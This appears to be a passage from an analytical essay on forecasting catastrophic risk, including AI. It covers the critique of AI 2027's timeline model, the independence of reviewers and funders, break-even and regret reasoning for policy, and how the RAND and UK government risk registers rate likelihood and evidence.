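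A computational physicist who writes as "titotal" had meant to ignore the AI 2027 story and wait for its predictions to fail. It kept spreading, so he examined the code behind one appendix in his spare time. The appendix forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is almost as long as the write-up it criticises.

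One of the appendix's two methods extends a trend in AI "time horizons". A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the model put it at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that it would first double in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of 40–45% to a version in which each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time then has a limit, however many doublings there are:

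4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each.

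The past data couldn't show whether this curve was right, because there were only 11 data points and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and he replied in public within five hours. He, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a fuller answer later in 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. These were some of the main points:

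| titotal's objection | The authors' response |
|---|---|
| The accelerating curve has little support and always reaches infinity | They kept it, and now think it deserved more than 45% |
| Run backwards, the model implies that AI research is about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but one forecaster's own estimate was 3–30% | They found a bug in the code and fixed it |
| A graph they had shown the public did not come from the model | They agreed and apologised |
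| One argument for acceleration pointed the other way | They agreed to remove it |
| A curve fitted to test scores never entered the calculation | They agreed to explain that they had set the dates by judgement |

titotal made a mistake too. The critique first claimed that the write-up had left out an important input, which was in fact in one of its tables. titotal corrected this and apologised.

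The authors paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after fixes to everything the two critics pointed out and a few smaller problems that the authors found. This nearly doubled the expected wait from the date of publication. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The bug that titotal exposed accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

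The authors did not accept that their model was bad. They said revisions of this size are normal in such a young field, and that correcting some inputs to another researcher's earlier model had moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. That is a fair defence of their conduct, but it also means readers should expect the next model's date to move by several years once somebody checks it.

In two cases, access to the code mattered more for finding errors than the number of readers. Hundreds of people had read drafts of *AI 2027* without catching a bug in its model. titotal found signs of the bug by running the model backwards and comparing the result with what the forecasters believed about the past. Roodman had likewise re-run an analysis and found problems that journal referees missed.

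The popularity of AI 2027 also mattered, since titotal checked its model only because so many people were taking the story seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the exchange and remarked that the way to get a thoughtful critique is to post a wrong answer at length. But a model with the same bug and only fifty readers might never get such a check, even if one of those readers was a minister or a major donor.

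### How independent are the reviewers?

Critics worry that the people who check this research depend on the same funders as the people who produce it. A researcher who offended a funder as large as Open Philanthropy would have few other sources of funding. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, told Wiblin and Harris he feared that he might do the wrong thing and never find out, because people were afraid to criticise him.

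The interview shows how closely connected these organisations are. Wiblin worked for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and told listeners that its largest funder was Good Ventures, the foundation that Karnofsky advised. He didn't think this had affected the interview. Listeners can't check that, but they can at least take the connection into account.

As precautions, Open Philanthropy avoided providing too large a share of some organisations' funding and required its staff to include the best argument against any grant they recommended. Karnofsky also liked the idea of giving money to other people to distribute as they saw fit, though some of his colleagues were less keen. He mentioned the EA Funds as another option for donors, but Open Philanthropy staff ran some of them, so money from a different fund could still reflect the same people's judgement.

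Shared friends and assumptions are harder to deal with than shared funding, because they can lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. When their estimates are averaged, the number of fully independent reviewers they are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones, so two fully independent reviewers would do slightly better. Nobody has measured this correlation for research on catastrophic risk, but organisers can lower it by choosing reviewers with different professions and views.

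Authors who rely on one another's work can also make one judgement look like several. If three reports give a 10% chance of some catastrophe but took the figure from the same survey, the reader has only one source. A similar problem arises when the same people work on several estimates, as with some of those for bioterrorism and influenza. Authors can reduce the problem by saying where each number came from, as Muehlhauser's guide to reasoning transparency recommends.

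Cremer and Kemp argued that people who study existential risk had neglected what other fields know about assessing risk, and they wanted the field to become more diverse. The *AI 2027* episode supports them in one respect. Physicists routinely test models against past data, and titotal did this with the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecasters admitted that they had not tried it before publishing. However, they paid for the criticism and changed the model, so an outsider was able to influence their work.

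### What funders keep private

Outsiders can criticise only the reasoning they can see. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, explained that its reasons had become too complicated to set out without a lot of work. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about the risks of AI, which still gave only a broad outline of the case. He added that publishing a grantee's plans could help its political opponents, and that writing about some subjects risked harassment or damaging misunderstandings. In rare cases, Open Philanthropy would delay publishing even the amount and recipient of a grant.

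Grantees have an interest in privacy too. The early Open Philanthropy post describes weeks or even months of negotiation over what Open Philanthropy could publish about an organisation. These discussions often corrected its mistakes, but they also gave the organisation a chance to soften the criticism. The post also describes a funder that kept its reasoning private because the reasoning fell short of academic standards and would not look credible, so outsiders could not check it.

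A funder's influence can be hard to judge from outside even when the grant is public. Open Philanthropy wanted its seat on OpenAI's board to argue for safer practices. When asked in 2018 whether he had made a useful contribution there, Karnofsky said it would not be appropriate to separate his own influence from what OpenAI had done. Board members often have good reasons for discretion, but outsiders could not tell whether that part of the grant was working.

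Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy got few useful criticisms from the general public, because it couldn't give the public the full case for its decisions. It relied instead on the communities that knew most about each issue. In a small field, these are often the people who receive or hope to receive the funder's grants, so they have the most to lose by criticizing it.

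## When should such uncertain estimates guide decisions?

Even an estimate that withstands strong criticism may be too weak to justify a law. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on anyone's figure for the chance that AI causes human extinction. They object only to governments using such forecasts, not to researchers or companies making them, because a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification. A ban on releasing AI models openly would harm people who benefit from those models now, and an expert's guess of 10% would be a poor justification to give them.

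### The case against using the numbers

A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents because drivers resemble one another, and their estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which accidents they count. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

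Theory works for estimating asteroid risk because astronomers can use data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin farming. For AI, some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption has much weaker support than the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't help forecasters estimate whether people would lose control of the machine.

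A good track record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts except that they never go below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. An organiser would need about a trillion questions with the Brier score, or a hundred million with a logarithmic score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher.

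The arithmetic behind the objection about track records overstates how hard it is to detect a forecaster who is too cautious. An organiser could ask only about very unlikely events. If the forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and those estimates were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened, so seeing none would be evidence that the estimates were too high. But the objection still holds, because someone who judges rare floods well may still misjudge AI.

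People's estimates differ widely when they have no cases, theory or relevant record to draw on. After months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low. They think the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to call for restrictions, not on those who oppose restrictions.

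### Why numbers may still help

A government that ignores the forecasts and leaves AI developers alone still acts as though the risk is too small to justify restricting them. Beard and colleagues argue that people have to quantify risks to rank them or trade one off against another. Gain-of-function research involves such a trade-off, because it might help prevent a natural pandemic but could also start a pandemic itself.

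Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. This rules out every policy that is worth having only if the risk is real. Under the same rule, a town might plant a riverside park, which people enjoy in dry years, but it would never build a flood wall. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

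People can use the same word for very different estimates, and giving numbers makes the disagreement visible. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show how differently people interpret the same number, since they would use the label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. But nobody would have noticed the difference if Khan had given only the label.

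A single number can still hide how little its author knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. The probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. If the hidden sides resemble those you have seen, it is one in three.

Lohn uses "Belief" for the strength of the evidence in favour of a claim, here 1/6, and "Plausibility" for what is left after subtracting the evidence against it, here 4/6. The gap between them measures ignorance. Two experts could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and mean very different things:

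| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the event is. This takes little extra effort and would show policymakers whether an estimate of 25% rests on strong or weak evidence. But the answers are still judgements, and a minister who learns that the probability is between 0.1% and 99.7% still has to decide what to do.

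### When the exact figure matters

It may be enough to know whether the probability is above some level. The break-even probability is the level at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, and a $1 billion programme would cut its probability by a tenth, for instance from 10% to 9%. The programme breaks even at 0.05%:

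$1 billion ÷ (0.1 × $20 trillion) = 0.0005

Here is its net benefit at three levels of risk, along with two more expensive measures that would also cut the risk by a tenth:

| Cost | Break-even probability | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.05% | $1 billion | $199 billion | $599 billion |
| $20 billion | 1% | −$18 billion | $180 billion | $580 billion |
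| $500 billion | 25% | −$498 billion | −$300 billion | $100 billion |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support the $1 billion programme and reject the $500 billion measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Only someone who puts the risk above 25% should support the $500 billion measure. For the $20 billion measure, the first two people have to settle their disagreement, because the break-even point lies between their estimates.

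These sums are greatly simplified. The share of the risk that a programme would remove is often as uncertain as the risk itself. If the $1 billion programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at a risk of 0.5%, and the first two people would disagree about it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this share is hard to define for AI. An asteroid stays on the same path until somebody tries to deflect it, but AI companies already work on controlling their systems because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "no effort to reduce the risk" would mean.

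The size of the loss also matters. Luca Righetti valued 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion in his model of bioterrorism. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be a loss of about $6,700 trillion, and the $500 billion measure would break even at a probability of 0.075%. If the loss includes everyone who might otherwise have lived in the future, almost any probability justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

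The formula also leaves out side effects and the timing of costs and benefits. A measure that breaks even may still be a poor choice, because the same money might do more good elsewhere.

### Weighing several arguments

Karnofsky describes two ways of making such decisions in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at every step of one model and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person works out what to do from each of several perspectives and gives little weight to any that depends on shaky guesses.

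Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. In his example, a sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then discounts the results. The thinker halves the vaccination figure twice, for doubts about the evidence and the organisation. The thinker cuts the space figure by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination, and 95% because charities like the first have a better record. These discounts divide the vaccination figure by 4 and the space figure by 8,000. The space charity therefore still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times as high, as it easily could be if the calculation includes everyone who might live on other planets.

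A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one consideration among several, alongside expert opinion and the record of similar charities. They limit its influence, however large the result, because it is so uncertain. Karnofsky would give a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty no more weight than one that makes it ten times as promising. He compares the person doing the calculation to someone who knows they are drunk and has just thought of a good reason to jump from a height. They should distrust the conclusion, because they would be using the same impaired judgement to correct it.

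The main weakness of cluster thinking is that other people can't easily check it. Karnofsky admits that he sometimes finds no fault in an argument but still gives it little weight. A minister who justified a ban, or the refusal of one, that way would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test of public justification. Cluster thinking also favours the familiar, which is a problem when judging events that have never happened. Karnofsky says he was at first too dismissive of several ideas he later thought important, including some people's views on which catastrophic risks are most worrying. He therefore uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

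### Spreading the money

A funder can also limit the damage from a bad estimate by dividing its money among several views of what matters. Karnofsky notes in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that some people think chickens have almost no moral importance compared with humans, while others think they have at least 1–10% as much. Someone who holds the second view could rank work on factory farming far above global health, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

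Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a moral concern that includes animals. The organisation divides its money mainly by how credible it finds each worldview, because it doubts that they can be compared on any common scale.

It also gives the case against this policy. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one, and a philanthropist has even less reason to diversify, since giving has no equivalent of going bankrupt. Coefficient Giving replies that it doesn't know which worldview is best and may never find out. Even if worldviews could be compared on a common scale, each has a limited number of excellent projects, so a large funder that backed just one would soon be funding its weaker projects while better ones under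 other worldviews went unfunded. This applies less to small donors, who may do better to concentrate on one area.

The main weakness is that the split depends on how the funder defines its worldviews. If four worldviews had equal shares, catastrophic risk would get 25%. If the funder treated AI and pandemics as separate worldviews, there would be five, and those two together would get 40%. If it kept them together, it would still need the disputed estimates to divide the 25% between them. A government can use the same approach for its research budget but not for a ban, because a ban can't be divided into shares.

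### Robust measures and precaution

Planners can avoid assigning probabilities by looking for a measure that does reasonably well in every scenario they consider, but "reasonably well" can mean different things. Suppose a government must choose between doing nothing, the $1 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk, and a $500 billion programme that removes nine-tenths of it. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option in the same scenario.

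| Option | Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Net benefit if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $1,300 billion |
| $1 billion programme | $1 billion | $199 billion | $1,101 billion |
| $500 billion programme | −$482 billion | $1,300 billion | $483 billion |

A planner who wants a programme that is better than none in both scenarios will choose the $1 billion programme. One who wants to minimise the largest regret will choose the $500 billion programme. But if the highest risk on the list were 5% instead of 10%, the $1 billion programme would also have the smallest maximum regret, at $301 billion. The main weakness of these rules is that somebody has to decide which scenarios to include, partly by judging how likely they are.

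A precautionary rule is stricter. If an activity could plausibly cause a catastrophe, people should stop it until someone shows that it is safe. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, include such a measure, a pause in AI development until safety protocols are in place, in their list of ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely. (The co-author is Anu Narayanan of the research organisation RAND, not the critic of AI forecasts.)

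Precaution works badly when stopping is also dangerous. A pause in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead, and a pause in research on dangerous viruses might delay a vaccine. Precaution also needs some limit on which dangers count as plausible, or it would forbid almost everything.

Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. A precautionary rule requires developers to show that AI is safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want those who favour restrictions to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is too weak to prove either, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the choice of rule determines whether AI is restricted.

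### Paying for information first

A government could instead pay for research and decide later. Suppose it is considering only the $500 billion programme that removes nine-tenths of the risk, and thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If it goes ahead now, the expected net benefit is $409 billion, the average of a $1,300 billion gain if the risk is 10% and a $482 billion loss if it is 0.1%.

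A study that revealed the true risk would let the government cancel the programme when the risk was low. It would have a 50% chance of avoiding the $482 billion loss, so it would be worth up to $241 billion. A study that gave the right answer only 75% of the time would be worth about $18 billion. One that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because the government would do best to go ahead even if the study indicated a low risk.

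The main weakness of waiting for research is that the answer may come too late or be too vague to change the decision. The laboratory trial with novices, for instance, was partly out of date before it ended. Safety tests on today's AI models do little to show whether alignment is easy or hard. A government can often begin a cheap programme while it waits for evidence about an expensive one.

### How governments assess these risks

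In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND prepared it for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Willis and colleagues covered six hazards and rated the quality of the evidence separately from the likelihood:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, but limited knowledge of when, where and with what global effects |
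| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | A geological record and astronomical observations |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Robust temperature predictions for the near term, less certain later |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
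| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues express confidence in words, and their report includes a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they are most willing to give a figure when a hazard has a physical record. Using words avoids false precision, but an official dividing a budget between pandemics and AI gets no number for either. Willis and colleagues recommend more research to reduce the uncertainty, planning where the evidence is adequate, and strategies that allow for uncertainty research cannot remove.

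The British government does put numbers on most of its risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which it published in July, covers 95 risks, of which eight are linked scenarios. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), and panels of experts from industry, charities and universities review the assessments. They then place its likelihood in one of five bands:

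| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

The government estimates likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. It expresses its uncertainty partly through the width of the bands. But a band doesn't show how good the evidence is, so two risks in the same box on the government's chart could rest on evidence of very different quality.

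A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A likelihood score of 4 means a 5–25% chance over five years, or about 1–5.6% a year. Madhav and colleagues' estimates for pandemics that kill at least 10 million or at least 25 million people both fall within that range. These events aren't identical to the scenario, but officials would choose the same likelihood band with either estimate, so they don't need to settle which death toll fits the scenario better.

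The bands are much less useful for the rarest catastrophes. RAND puts the chance of a supereruption at about 0.03% over five years, which would place it in the lowest band with one-in-a-billion events. Leaving out highly unlikely extremes could also exclude much of the expected harm. In the pandemic simulations, a small share of very severe outbreaks accounts for most of the deaths.

The UK government accepts that it can't predict exactly how risks will unfold, so it also prepares for consequences that many of them share, such as the loss of essential services. It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that could help in almost any emergency. The government classes AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, one that does gradual harm over many years, and assesses it separately from the sudden emergencies that it scores from 1 to 5. But officials responsible for those emergencies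 have to show how AI could make them worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks.
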